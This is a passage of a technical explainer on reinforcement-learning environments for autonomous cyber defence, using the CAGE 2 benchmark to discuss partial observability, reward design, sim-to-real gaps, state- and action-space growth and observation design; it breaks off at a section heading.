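# Reinforcement-learning environments for cyber defence: partial observability, action detail and state-space size

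## Network defence as a reinforcement-learning problem

Autonomous cyber defence is the effort to build software that protects a computer network without waiting for a human operator. Such software uses the network's monitoring data to estimate which machines an attacker has taken over, then cleans or rebuilds them. Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The agent practises in an environment, a second program that stands in for the network and returns the consequences of the agent's actions.

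The designer of an environment must decide how much detail of the network to include. An agent learns quickly in a crude environment, but it may learn things that are useless on a real network. Adding detail makes the task more realistic but also gives the agent many more situations and choices to handle, sometimes too many for it to learn anything.

### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent picks actions according to its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. An episode is one run of the loop from a starting state until either a fixed number of steps has passed or a condition is met, such as a win or a loss.

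In network defence, researchers call the defender the blue agent, the attacker the red agent and the ordinary users green agents. Usually only the blue agent learns, and from its perspective the red and green agents are part of the environment, as are the hosts (the machines on the network).

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The agent maximises the expected value of

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

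where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives a hundred steps late weighs about 37 per cent of what it would weigh now; at γ = 0.9 it weighs practically nothing. This matters more in security than in most games. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, point to intruders who may enter a network months or years before they strike, and an agent with a short horizon has no incentive to look for them.

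The textbook model of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ) of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. Its central assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For example, if the state records that the attacker has administrator rights on a file server, how the attacker got them should make no difference to what can happen next. If the route still matters because the attacker also found a password along the way that opens other machines, the state must include that password, and adding such details makes the state grow quickly.

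An MDP suits chess, where both players see the whole board, but a network defender sees only logs and alerts. Hicks and colleagues note that one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state information, and no monitoring tool reports all of that, let alone the attacker's intentions. The usual model is therefore the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of observations Ω and an observation model O to the MDP, giving the tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ).

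| Part | Name | In a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Everything that determines what can happen next: who controls each host, which services run on it, what the attacker has already found out |
| A | Actions | The defender's commands, most of them aimed at one host |
| P | Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the defender's command |
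| R | Rewards | Penalties for compromised hosts, for lost services and for disruptive commands |
| Ω | Observations | Every reading that the monitoring could produce |
| O | Observation model | The chance of each reading, given the true state and the last command; for example, the chance that a break-in raises an alarm |
| γ | Discount factor | The weight of later penalties against immediate ones |

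P includes the attacker's behaviour. This causes no problem while the attacker follows a fixed rule, but if the attacker adapts, P changes during training and the agent has to keep adjusting. Including O means the policy cannot take the state as input. A network can look quiet because nothing has happened or because an alarm failed, and the current reading alone cannot distinguish the two. The agent therefore has to use the history of readings, for instance by keeping a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states.

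### Why defenders train in simulators

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so on a working network it would rebuild healthy servers during office hours. A real network also cannot be reset often enough for training. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of training rounds somewhere between thousands and millions, each starting from a known state and ending in a reset.

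Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, trained a defender for 400 iterations of 100 episodes, with 100 steps in each episode, for a total of four million steps. At one minute per step on real machines, the run would take more than seven and a half years.

In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) proved, for a causal model of one standard scenario, that passive observation is not enough to determine what a defender's interventions would achieve. An agent therefore cannot learn to defend the network from its records alone, and needs either the model itself or controlled experiments. The result is obvious in hindsight, as they note, but it explains why virtually every method in the field assumes access to a simulator.

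A simulator computes the effects of actions from rules. When the agent restores a host, the program just changes a few variables. An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or in containers, so the same command rebuilds a machine and takes as long as a real rebuild. Emulation is slow and expensive. Simulators can contain artefacts, which are regularities that exist only in the simulator's code. An agent that exploits them can score very well in training and behave unpredictably elsewhere.

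Some projects use both simulation and emulation. CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has separate contractors for each, and then requires a test on part of an actual network. The Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), the simulator behind much of the published work, was also meant to include an emulator, but its public release contains only the simulator. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024) reports that CybORG's developers confirmed they had stopped work on the emulator. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) attributes needless complexity and slow training in CybORG to an architecture designed with emulation in mind. Its simplified rewrite of one CybORG scenario ran about 950 times faster with a hundred copies in parallel on one processor.

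### CAGE 2, the standard example

That scenario is CAGE 2, the second challenge in the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation series. The competition ran from April to July 2022, according to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* (2022). Researchers have continued to use the scenario since then, and Le and Stadler count more than 35 methods for it. It is small enough to describe in full, yet it has most of the difficulties of larger environments.

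The network belongs to a factory and has three subnets separated by firewalls. The user subnet holds five ordinary workstations, User0 to User4. The enterprise subnet holds three servers and the machine the defender works from. The operational subnet holds three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

Each episode begins with the red agent already in control of User0. To advance, it repeats a fixed sequence in which it discovers the hosts on a subnet, scans a host for its services, exploits a weakness in one of them, and then escalates from ordinary access to root access (full administrative control). On the operational server it can then disrupt the service, a step the challenge calls "impact". The developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired release of CAGE 2, gives the possible routes. User1 and User2 lead to the enterprise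 server Ent1, while User3 and User4 lead to Ent0. Either server leads to Ent2, which leads to the operational server.

Two scripted attackers use these routes. B-line starts with knowledge of the layout and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without it and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before it moves to the next one. (There is a third "attacker", Sleep, which does nothing and so tests whether the defender can recognise peace.)

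Against them the blue agent has four kinds of command that matter:

- **Analyse** inspects one host and reveals whether the attacker has compromised it.
- **Remove** evicts an attacker who has only ordinary access. It fails against root access.
- **Restore** rebuilds the host and evicts the attacker at either level, but interrupts service and deletes any decoys there.
- **Decoy** starts a fake service, against which an exploit always fails.

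With eight kinds of decoy, two commands that need no target and 13 possible targets for the rest, this comes to 145 actions.

Le and Stadler's POMDP formulation of the scenario shows why the state has to include more than who controls each host. For each host, it records the attacker's level of access, the running services and the services the attacker saw in the last scan. The attacker picks its exploit from the scanned services, so a decoy started after the scan gives no protection until the attacker scans again. Restoring a host does not send the attacker back to the beginning either, because the host returns to the "scanned" condition and the next exploit can follow immediately. A model without the scanned services would miss both effects, and a defender trained on it would have no reason to place its decoys early.

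The rewards are all penalties, so a perfect score is zero. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, who describe the challenge in detail, give the reward at each step as

R = −0.1 × (hosts under red control − 1) − (servers under red control) − (1 if blue restores) − (10 if red disrupts the operational server)

The "− 1" in the first bracket leaves out User0, because blue can never evict red from it. Suppose red has root access on User1, Ent1, Ent2 and the operational server, and disrupts the last of these. Blue loses 0.1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13.1 points on that step. Rebuilding User1 at the outset would have lost blue 1 point, as much as leaving it in red's hands for ten steps. Rebuilding this workstation is worthwhile mainly because red can use it to reach more valuable hosts, and the agent has to learn this from penalties that arrive several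 steps later.

Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the organisers ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length. The attacker's actions never end an episode early.

Published accounts of the penalties differ slightly. Le and Stadler set them by subnet, with 0.1 for a user host and 1 for any host in the enterprise or operational subnet, and so do Hammar and colleagues. The guide from the Alan Turing Institute gives 0.1 for the three ordinary operational hosts and 1 only for the operational server. Accounts also differ on when the penalty applies. Le and Stadler apply it after any successful break-in, whereas Kiely and colleagues apply it only for root access. The difference over the ordinary operational hosts cannot affect results against B-line, which never touches them, but it could shift scores against Meander. These discrepancies are reason enough to treat small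 differences between papers' results with some suspicion.

Papers also disagree about how many hosts CAGE 2 has, because they count the same network differently. The full list has 13 entries: five workstations, three enterprise servers, the defender's machine, three operational hosts and the operational server. Le and Stadler count 11 because their host table omits the defender's machine and User0. Emerson and colleagues treat both as unusual, saying that the defender is not a stationary host in the network and that User0 is a foothold for red that does not function as a proper user machine. Nyberg and Johnson give 13 for the scenario but 16 for the original network in graph form, because their graph includes routers.

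### Two gaps between training and a real network

An agent that defends the simulated network in CAGE 2 well may not defend a real one well. The difference between performance in training and on a real network is usually called the sim-to-real gap. Hicks and colleagues' paper on this gap grew out of a November 2025 workshop, where 25 people from universities, companies and government compared their experience of building reinforcement-learning environments for cyber defence. The paper divides the gap into two parts and argues that building better simulators addresses only one of them.

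The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. This gap is large in CAGE 2. Its attackers are short scripts. Its description includes a green agent that causes false alarms, but Nyberg and Johnson note that the challenge evaluation never used it, so a defender could do well without learning to distinguish unusual user activity from an intrusion. Some of the original environment's behaviour was also due to coding errors. According to the Turing Institute's guide, the remove command always returned success, even when it had failed.

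The modelling gap lies in the interface between the agent and the network. Hicks and colleagues break this interface into four choices: how continuous events become time steps, what the agent observes, which actions it has, and how rewards express the defender's aims. In CAGE 2, for example, analysing a host and rebuilding one each take exactly one step. Red and blue both act within the same step, so the program needs rules for conflicting actions. A restore overrides an attempt to escalate, but an exploit overrides a restore. Real networks have no such rules, but an agent trained in CAGE 2 will learn to rely on them.

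These gaps can vary separately. A laboratory would have a narrow virtualisation gap but a wide modelling gap if it ran genuine operating systems on virtual machines, with realistic traffic and a skilled human attacker, but gave the agent only one bit of information per host and three commands. Hicks and colleagues hold that poor virtualisation limits what an agent can achieve on a real network however good the modelling is, and that poor modelling limits the agent even in a faithful copy of the network. This seems right, though it rests on the considered judgement of practitioners rather than an experiment that varied one gap while holding the other fixed. Hicks and colleagues also believe that the field's main bottleneck is formulating the problem rather than choosing a learning algorithm.

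If so, each detail in an environment needs its own justification, weighing its benefit against the difficulty it adds for the learner. More detail brings a model closer to the original but requires more computation and weakens generalisation. In their model of CAGE 2, Hammar and colleagues therefore include just enough detail for the model's optimal strategy to match the best known results in practice. They could check this by running the strategy in CybORG. The check is far harder for a real network, whereas the drawbacks of extra detail appear in the first training run. For example, having eight kinds of decoy in CAGE 2 instead of a single decoy command adds 91 actions, which is justified only if the agent learns to choose among the decoys better than a fixed rule would.

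## How finer detail multiplies states and actions

The 91 extra actions come from a short multiplication. Almost every command in CAGE 2 needs a target, so a new kind of command adds one action for each host, and a new host adds one action for each kind of command. With H possible targets, c commands that take a target and c₀ commands that take none, the number of actions is

A = c₀ + H × c

CAGE 2 has two commands that take no target (sleep and monitor) and 11 that take one of 13 targets (analyse, remove, restore and eight decoys), which gives 2 + 13 × 11 = 145 actions. Without the decoys there would be 41 actions (2 + 13 × 3), and with one generic decoy command there would be 54 (2 + 13 × 4).

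These totals vary slightly with what is counted. Nyberg and Johnson found eight decoys in the challenge's code but only seven in its documentation, and seven would make 132 actions. The model by Le and Stadler has one "do nothing" action, 11 hosts and a decoy for each of nine services, so the same calculation gives 1 + 11 × 12 = 133.

This growth is fairly mild. A network of 1,000 hosts with CAGE 2's commands would have 11,002 actions, which is a lot for a learner but few enough for a computer to store as a list. The number of actions becomes unmanageable when a command has several parameters.

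### Commands with several parameters

Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, use the example of an agent that manages a firewall's list of rules. Each rule specifies a permission (allow or deny), a source address, a destination address, a protocol and a port. They note that even a fairly small network can give such an agent thousands of actions. Take 13 hosts, three protocols and ten ports, and leave out rules about a host's traffic to itself:

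2 permissions × 13 sources × 12 destinations × 3 protocols × 10 ports = 9,360 possible rules

Doubling the hosts to 26 raises the total to 39,000, because hosts appear twice in the product. Keeping 13 hosts but allowing all 65,536 port numbers gives a total of about 61 million. If the agent can delete rules as well as create them, each total doubles.

A flat action space has one entry for each of these combinations. In a multi-discrete action space, the agent chooses each field separately, so the options add up instead of multiplying. The firewall agent needs 2 + 13 + 13 + 3 + 10 = 41 outputs, or 67 with 26 hosts. The destination field has all 13 options again because the agent chooses it independently of the source. The match with CAGE 2's 41 actions without decoys is a coincidence.

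This shrinks the agent's output layer but not the set of rules. The 41 outputs can be combined in 10,140 ways, slightly more than in the flat list, and 780 of these combinations are useless because the source and destination are the same. Palmer and colleagues note that deleting a rule that does not exist is also invalid, and that the agent still has to explore the combinations.

### Counting states

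Each additional host adds to the number of actions but multiplies the number of states. If each host can be in k conditions, n hosts have kⁿ joint states. With seven conditions per host, two hosts have 49 joint states and eleven have about two billion.

In Le and Stadler's model, the attacker's access to a host takes one of seven values: the host is unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, broken into with ordinary rights, broken into with superuser rights, under root control, or interrupted. The running services and the scanned services are two further sets. With m services in all, each set has 2ᵐ possible forms, since each service is either in it or not. The number of states is therefore

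|S| = (7 × 2ᵐ × 2ᵐ)ⁿ

Le and Stadler put the total on the order of 10³⁹, but their formula gives about 8 × 10⁶⁸ for their own network. The appendix lists 11 hosts and nine different services, which makes 7 × 2⁹ × 2⁹ = 1,835,008 states per host. No whole-number value of m gives 10³⁹, since m = 4 gives 6 × 10³⁵ states and m = 5 gives 3 × 10⁴². The paper does not show the calculation, but Le and Stadler may have counted one set of services instead of two, which would give (7 × 2⁹)¹¹, or 1.25 × 10³⁹. The discrepancy does not affect their method, which never lists the states.

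Other models of the same challenge give different totals. For each host, the causal model by Hammar and colleagues records one of five intrusion levels, whether the service is up or down, and whether each decoy is on or off, but not what the attacker scanned. With eight decoys, this makes 5 × 2 × 2⁸ = 2,560 states per host, not counting the number of clients and the attacker's last action, which the model also tracks. *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Li, Hammar and Bertsekas, 2025) gives at least 10⁴⁷ states for CAGE 2.

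| What the model records for each host | States per host | States for 11 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Access level only (7 values) | 7 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Intrusion level, service up or down, eight decoys | 2,560 | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| Access level and one set of nine services | 3,584 | 1.25 × 10³⁹ |
| Access level, running services and scanned services | 1,835,008 | 8 × 10⁶⁸ |

A state count therefore depends on the chosen model of CAGE 2, so comparing counts from two papers means little without their formulas. In the table, access levels account for about nine orders of magnitude, and each set of services adds almost 30 more.

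More detailed actions also enlarge the state, because the state has to include whatever the actions change. Suppose every kind of decoy can run on every one of the 13 targets. A single generic decoy is either present or absent on each target, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns. Eight kinds give 2¹⁰⁴ patterns, or about 2 × 10³¹. Splitting the generic decoy into eight therefore adds 91 actions but multiplies the number of decoy patterns by 2⁹¹. The firewall example has 4,680 combinations of source, destination, protocol and port. If the firewall can allow or deny each one independently, it has 2⁴⁶⁸⁰ possible settings, a number with 1,409 digits.

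Observations are far fewer than states. In Le and Stadler's model, the defender sees one of six values for each host, which gives 6¹¹, or about 3.6 × 10⁸, possible observations. Even using their lower figure for the number of states, an average observation is compatible with roughly 3 × 10³⁰ states, too many for a defender to keep an exact probability for each. The usual CAGE 2 wrapper (code that simplifies the raw readings) produces four bits for each of 13 hosts, so there are at most 2⁵², or 4.5 × 10¹⁵, different vectors. Li and colleagues count at least 10²⁵ observations for the same challenge.

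### Several hosts at once, and many steps in a row

CAGE 2 lets the defender act on one host per step. If it could also command two different hosts at once, the 78 pairs of hosts and 11 × 11 pairs of commands would add 9,438 actions to the original 145. If each of the 13 hosts could receive one of the 11 commands or none in the same step, the total would be 12¹³, or about 10¹⁴. With c commands and H hosts, the total is (c + 1)ᴴ, which grows exponentially with the number of hosts.

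*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a model of this type. A service has K replicas, each either safe or controlled by the attacker, and at every step the defender decides for each replica whether to recover it. The model therefore has 2ᴷ states and 2ᴷ actions. Ten replicas give 1,024 of each, and 50 give about 10¹⁵ of each.

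They reduce the number of states by grouping replicas into network zones and recording only whether the attacker holds anything in each zone. With V zones there are 2ⱽ grouped states, so 50 replicas in five zones have only 32 grouped states. However, the defender still has 2⁵⁰ actions, and the grouped state does not show which replica in a zone needs recovering. The grouping would better suit a defender that recovers whole zones, although this would also restart healthy replicas.

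An agent with A actions can carry out Aᵀ different sequences in T steps, so the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. With CAGE 2's 145 actions, there are 7 × 10⁶⁴ sequences in the shortest episodes (30 steps) and 10²¹⁶ in the longest (100 steps). Removing the decoy actions leaves 41 actions and 2 × 10⁴⁸ sequences in 30 steps, so an action set three and a half times as large produces more than 10¹⁶ times as many sequences. Halving the length of a time step squares the number of sequences over the same period, because it doubles the number of steps.

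### What the counts mean for a learner

The simplest learners keep a table. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. An entry is not useful until the agent has updated it several times. *Markov Decision Process For Automatic Cyber Defense* (2022) states this requirement for its own Q-learning defender and suggests running more episodes and adjusting how often the agent tries random actions.

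The table has |S| × |A| entries. For a crude version of CAGE 2, with no decoys and each host either held by the attacker or not, this is 8,192 × 41 = 335,872. Le and Stadler's defender trained for four million steps, enough to update each of these entries about a dozen times if visits were spread evenly. With 10³⁹ states and 145 actions, the table would have more than 10⁴¹ entries, too many for any computer to store.

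Sample-complexity theory asks how much experience guarantees a nearly optimal policy. Suppose the learner can see the whole state and can test any action in any state of a simulator, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the standard worst-case requirement is

N ≈ |S| × |A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where ε is the permitted shortfall in total discounted reward. The requirement grows in proportion to the table. Going from 41 actions to 145 multiplies it by 3.5, while recording one more yes-or-no fact about each of 13 hosts multiplies it by 8,192. On this measure extra detail in the state is far more expensive than extra commands, and the worst thing about a new command may be the facts that it forces into the state.

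The absolute numbers are less reliable. At γ = 0.99, with an allowed shortfall of 1 out of a possible 100, the crude version of CAGE 2 would need about 3 × 10¹¹ samples. The bound has to hold for the worst-case environment of that size, where nothing learned in one state helps in any other, and networks are rarely that difficult. But the bound also assumes that the learner sees the true state, which a network defender does not.

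Large action sets hinder exploration more directly. An agent that picks uniformly among 145 actions has a 1 in 145 chance of starting a particular decoy on a particular host, and a 1 in 21,025 chance of picking two particular actions in succession. With one generic decoy and 54 actions, the second figure is 1 in 2,916. Real tasks are easier than these figures suggest, because many sequences are usually good enough. Choosing the parts of an action separately doesn't make random exploration easier, however. A random choice from the firewall's flat list has a 1 in 9,360 chance of finding a given rule, compared with 1 in 10,140 when each field is chosen at random.

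A neural network usually replaces the table. For example, a network with the 52-bit CAGE 2 observation as input, two hidden layers of 64 units (the size Le and Stadler used) and 145 outputs has 16,977 adjustable numbers. A table over the same observations would have 6.5 × 10¹⁷ entries. Because all observations share the network's numbers, each update changes the agent's behaviour in many situations. If the agent learns to rebuild an infected server while the workstations are quiet, it will tend to do so when one workstation shows a scan, even if that exact combination never occurred in training.

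Sharing weights across observations can also hurt learning when two observations differ in a single bit but require opposite commands. Training on one then makes the response to the other worse until the network has learned to separate them. A network also helps less with a flat action list than with a large state space, because the list needs one output per action. With 64 units in the last hidden layer, the 9,360 firewall rules would need 608,400 parameters in the output layer alone, compared with 2,665 for the 41 separate outputs.

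### Why a large count can still be easy

Le and Stadler's defender learned a strong policy even though it visited at most four million of the 10³⁹ possible states during training, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

One reason is that hosts may have little effect on each other. If the attacker strikes each of the 50 replicas independently, the defender can recover any number of them per step, and the total cost is the sum of the costs for each replica, then the joint problem has about 10¹⁵ states and as many actions. But it splits into 50 separate problems with two states and two actions each, which can be solved with 200 table entries in total. CAGE 2 doesn't split as neatly, because its attacker moves from host to host and its defender, limited to one command per step, must choose between them. Still, its hosts depend on each other only along a few fixed routes,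 so the condition of one workstation often doesn't affect what the defender should do about another.

Many of the states counted by the formula also never occur. In Le and Stadler's model, the defender can add decoys to a host but cannot switch off its genuine services. Four of the nine possible services on Ent1 are genuine, so only 2⁵ = 32 sets of running services are possible instead of 512. The attacker's record of scanned services is empty until the first scan and must include those four afterwards. These restrictions reduce the number of states for Ent1 from 1,835,008 to 5,184. Applied to all 11 hosts, they reduce the total from 8 × 10⁶⁸ to less than 10⁵³, and the attacker's limited routes rule out many more.

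An attack-side experiment shows the same effect in a table that fitted into memory. In *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2020), a Q-learning agent practised breaking into a simulated system with over two million states, calculated by formula. The program added table entries only when the agent first needed them. By the time the table reached 350,000 entries, the agent had learned a reasonable policy, with most of the improvement in the first few thousand episodes. The agent took a random action almost a third of the time, so the table's small size was not simply due to too little exploration.

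Finally, different states may call for the same response. Li and colleagues grouped their 10⁴⁷ or more states of CAGE 2 into 427,500 by keeping only the attacker's location, its next target and the arrangement of decoys. Computing a policy for the grouped problem took 8.5 minutes. Against the B-line attacker, the policy had a lower average cost than the three methods they compared it with, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm in this field. Several standard POMDP solvers could not handle CAGE 2.

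They also proved a bound on the error that such grouping introduces. If the best achievable cost varies by at most δ within any group of belief states, the estimated cost is within δ/(1 − γ) of the true optimum. The number of original states does not appear in this bound. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so a variation of 0.1 permits an error of up to 10 points. The bound is loose, and Li and colleagues expect smaller errors in practice. Finding groups with a small δ is the harder part. They chose the three features by hand to suit the structure of CAGE 2, and credit the result partly to that choice. B-line's fixed path probably helped too, since its location and next target nearly determine what it will do. An attacker with more varied behaviour might need more features.

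Many actions can be redundant, just as states can. Hammar and colleagues' tree search on the causal model skips decoys that are already running, evictions and rebuilds on hosts the attacker probably does not hold, and inspections and decoys on hosts it probably does hold. This shrank the search tree by around 90–95 per cent. With 5 to 15 seconds of search per step, the method was competitive with a defender that had trained for 2,000 minutes.

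*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) shows most clearly that the number of states does not by itself determine how hard a task is to learn. Bates and colleagues trained PPO defenders in Yawning Titan, a deliberately abstract simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 nodes arranged in a line. The number of possible infection patterns rises from 4 to about 10¹⁵, but they increased the training only fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5 million steps. On 50 nodes, with the attacker moving before the defender in each step, all 25 training runs found the optimal policy when the reward was +1 for every step that ended with no node infected. With the same network and commands, none of the 25 runs did so when the reward was −1 for each infected node.

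A line with a fixed entry point is a favourable case, because a defender that keeps cleaning the entry node will see almost none of the 10¹⁵ patterns. When the order of moves varied, so that red could sometimes act twice before blue responded, defenders trained with the +1 reward no longer protected the 50-node network, and the average number of infected nodes rose from 0.9 to 27. Network size mattered too, as these defenders allowed 0.6 infected nodes on the smallest network and 9.75 on the largest, averaged over the three orders of play.

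## What the defender is shown

At each step, a CAGE 2 defender receives 52 bits that summarise a much longer dictionary produced by CybORG. The dictionary lists the processes, network connections and files on each host under the host's name. Its length varies from step to step, but a standard neural network needs an input of fixed length, so CAGE 2 includes a wrapper that converts the dictionary into the 52 bits. In 2024, Nyberg and Johnson knew of no work on CAGE 2 in which the defenders did not use this wrapper.

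### From network activity to 52 bits

If the attacker breaks into the enterprise server Ent0, the simulator adds the new process and its connections to the entry for Ent0. The wrapper then applies fixed rules to this entry to give the server two labels. The activity label (none, scan or exploit) depends on which ports the connections use. The access label (no, unknown, user or privileged) depends on the number of open connections and the list of files. Each label takes two bits, so the vector for all 13 hosts has 52 bits. Because three activity labels and four access labels give only 12 combinations per host, there are at most 12¹³ (about 10¹⁴) different vectors, rather than 2⁵².

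The POMDP model by Le and Stadler gives each host one of six readings instead. Their rules show how little some readings reveal:

| What happens on the host | What the defender reads |
|---|---|
| The attacker scans it | Scan |
| The attacker tries an exploit and the detection system notices | Alarm |
| The attacker tries an exploit and the detection system misses it | Scan |
| The attacker escalates to root access | No activity |
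| The defender analyses it after a break-in but before escalation | Alarm |
| The defender analyses it while the attacker has root access | Root access |
| The defender uses "remove" | Removal attempted |
| The defender uses "restore" | No activity |

An undetected exploit looks like another scan, and the defender sees escalation only if it analyses the host. The alarm after an exploit is the same whether the attacker got in or hit a decoy, and "Remove" gives the same reading whether or not it worked. In all these cases, the best next command depends on information missing from the current reading.

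The wrapper also drops each host's operating system and the ports in use, which matter because a decoy may need a particular operating system or a free port. An agent can still learn which decoys work on which hosts, because the same four bits of the vector always describe the same host. It can learn that a certain decoy fails on the host in the third position, but not that the operating system is the reason. If two hosts swapped positions in the vector, the agent would keep choosing decoys for the old order.

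Nyberg and Johnson encountered this when they rearranged the vector as a graph, which has no fixed order. Their agent could no longer tell which hosts accepted which decoys, or which host was User0, the workstation that the defender can never clean, so they removed the decoys and User0 from the agent's options. Labelling every host would have restored the information, but the agent would then have learned rules specific to those machines.

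Some researchers have restored part of the lost detail. The runner-up in the CAGE 2 competition, a team from the Alan Turing Institute, added information about the number of ports on each host to the observation for its policy against B-line, but not for its policy against Meander. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, returned to the dictionary and identified the minimum information needed to rebuild the wrapper's labels. Their agent sees details such as the open ports on each host and the number of connections between hosts, as well as its own last command and whether the simulator reported success. Because the observations differ, their scores are hard to compare with earlier ones, so the experiment does not show how much the wrapper's compression lowers the score.

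### Impossible readings and thin ones

The practitioners at the 2025 workshop repeatedly complained of two opposite errors in observation design. According to Hicks and colleagues, some environments supply "magic" observations that no real monitoring tool could produce. An example is a flag, copied from the simulator's state, that shows whether a host is compromised. Other environments compress observations so heavily that the agent receives less information than a human operator would.

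A single design can show the defender both too much and too little. A single, always correct "compromised" bit per host gives the defender certainty that no sensor can provide, but withholds evidence that any analyst could look up, such as which account logged in and from where. An agent that relies on this bit has no equivalent on a real network and has never learned to use the evidence available there.

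Hicks and colleagues recommend including whatever a defender could reasonably obtain, so that the observation comes as close as possible to having the Markov property. But adding irrelevant readings that vary a lot makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn to ignore them.

They also recommend that later observations show the effects of an action. The CAGE 4 challenge does not follow this recommendation. It has a team of defenders whose actions can take several steps, and if a defender issues a new order while an earlier one is still running, the simulator drops the new order without an error message. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the challenge, notes that the documented observation does not show whether the defender is busy. The agent still receives a reward for the dropped order, and still loses one point if that order was a restore. The audit identifies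 this as a handicap in training but does not measure it. A real operator would know that a rebuild was still in progress, and one extra bit per defender would give the agent the same information.

Operators also keep a list of unhandled alerts. A defender that can issue only one command per round needs a similar record, since several alerts may arrive together. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) adds this record to the observation, along with signs of compromise on each host. Adding information about access to decoys, which legitimate users have little reason to touch, improved the defence by a further 11 per cent.

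### Observations from detectors

In *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024) object to simulators that take observations straight from the network's state, because the agent then has to act as a detector too. Organisations already have detectors, so the defender's job is to decide what to do about their alerts.

Cyberwheel, an environment built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, puts a layer of simulated detectors between the network and the agent. Each attacker action generates a base alert, which records the source host, the target hosts, the services involved and the technique, using the names in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The detectors represent intrusion-detection systems, some of which watch a single host while others watch network traffic. They can drop a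 base alert, add noise to it or create a false alert. Cyberwheel then converts the resulting alerts into a vector for the agent.

In one Cyberwheel example, malware on host A exploits a service on host B. One detector reports malware on host A, another reports nothing, and a third reports an exploit on host C. The agent has to act on these conflicting results. Cyberwheel also has an emulated version, in which a converter builds the observation vector from the emulator's logs.

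This design doesn't guarantee realism, which depends on how the user sets up the detectors. A detector that passed on every base alert unchanged would give the agent the attacker's exact target and technique, which is another magic observation.

*CyberWorld* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving both out of the observations for its Cyberwheel defender. The defender gets five bits for each host: whether it is present, whether it is a decoy, whether it is isolated, whether it is the source of an alert now, and whether it has ever been. A network of 15 hosts takes 75 bits, plus five for each place reserved for a decoy. The last bit records past alerts but cannot distinguish one old alert from twenty recent ones.

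They also tested whether the form of the observation matters when its content stays nearly the same. Their agents learned a predictive model of the network and practised inside it. One version received the bits, another received the bits and a map of the network, and a third received the same record as English sentences. Against an attacker that chose its targets by following the network's layout, the text version needed an average of 7,850 steps to beat a simple rule that deploys decoys and then stops. The version with the map needed 15,750 steps, and the version with only the bits needed 31,650, with one of its three runs never beating the rule. Against the other three attackers they could score, the bits did about as well with the map as without it. The ranking is tentative because each version had three runs or fewer. Processing text also takes much more computation.

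*CyberWorld* covers networks of up to 100 hosts. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) uses observations from Cyberwheel's detectors on 1,010 hosts. At that size, even five bits per host would make an observation vector of more than 5,000 bits.

NetForge RL (Jankowski, 2026) gives its defenders something closer to raw logs. Each significant event produces a record in the format of a Windows event log. An encoder turns the record into 128 numbers based on its character sequences, so the encoder does not depend on one log format. Each defender receives the average of the eight most recent encoded records from its part of the network, plus some features of the local hosts.

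The averaging dilutes evidence of an attack with ordinary logins. A single record of an attack has a weight of one eighth, and it drops out of the average once eight newer records have arrived, even if they are all ordinary logins.

Realistic logs are also slow to produce. The full environment runs at about 144 steps per second on a laptop. A reduced version reaches 250,000 steps per second by running 4,096 copies at once, but it replaces the logs with one alert score per host, computed from the host's true state. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the logs do not account for the whole gap. Jankowski warns that policies do not transfer between the two versions. His one training run used the reduced version, so it does not show whether an agent can learn to defend a network from the encoded logs.

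### Recording that a fact is known

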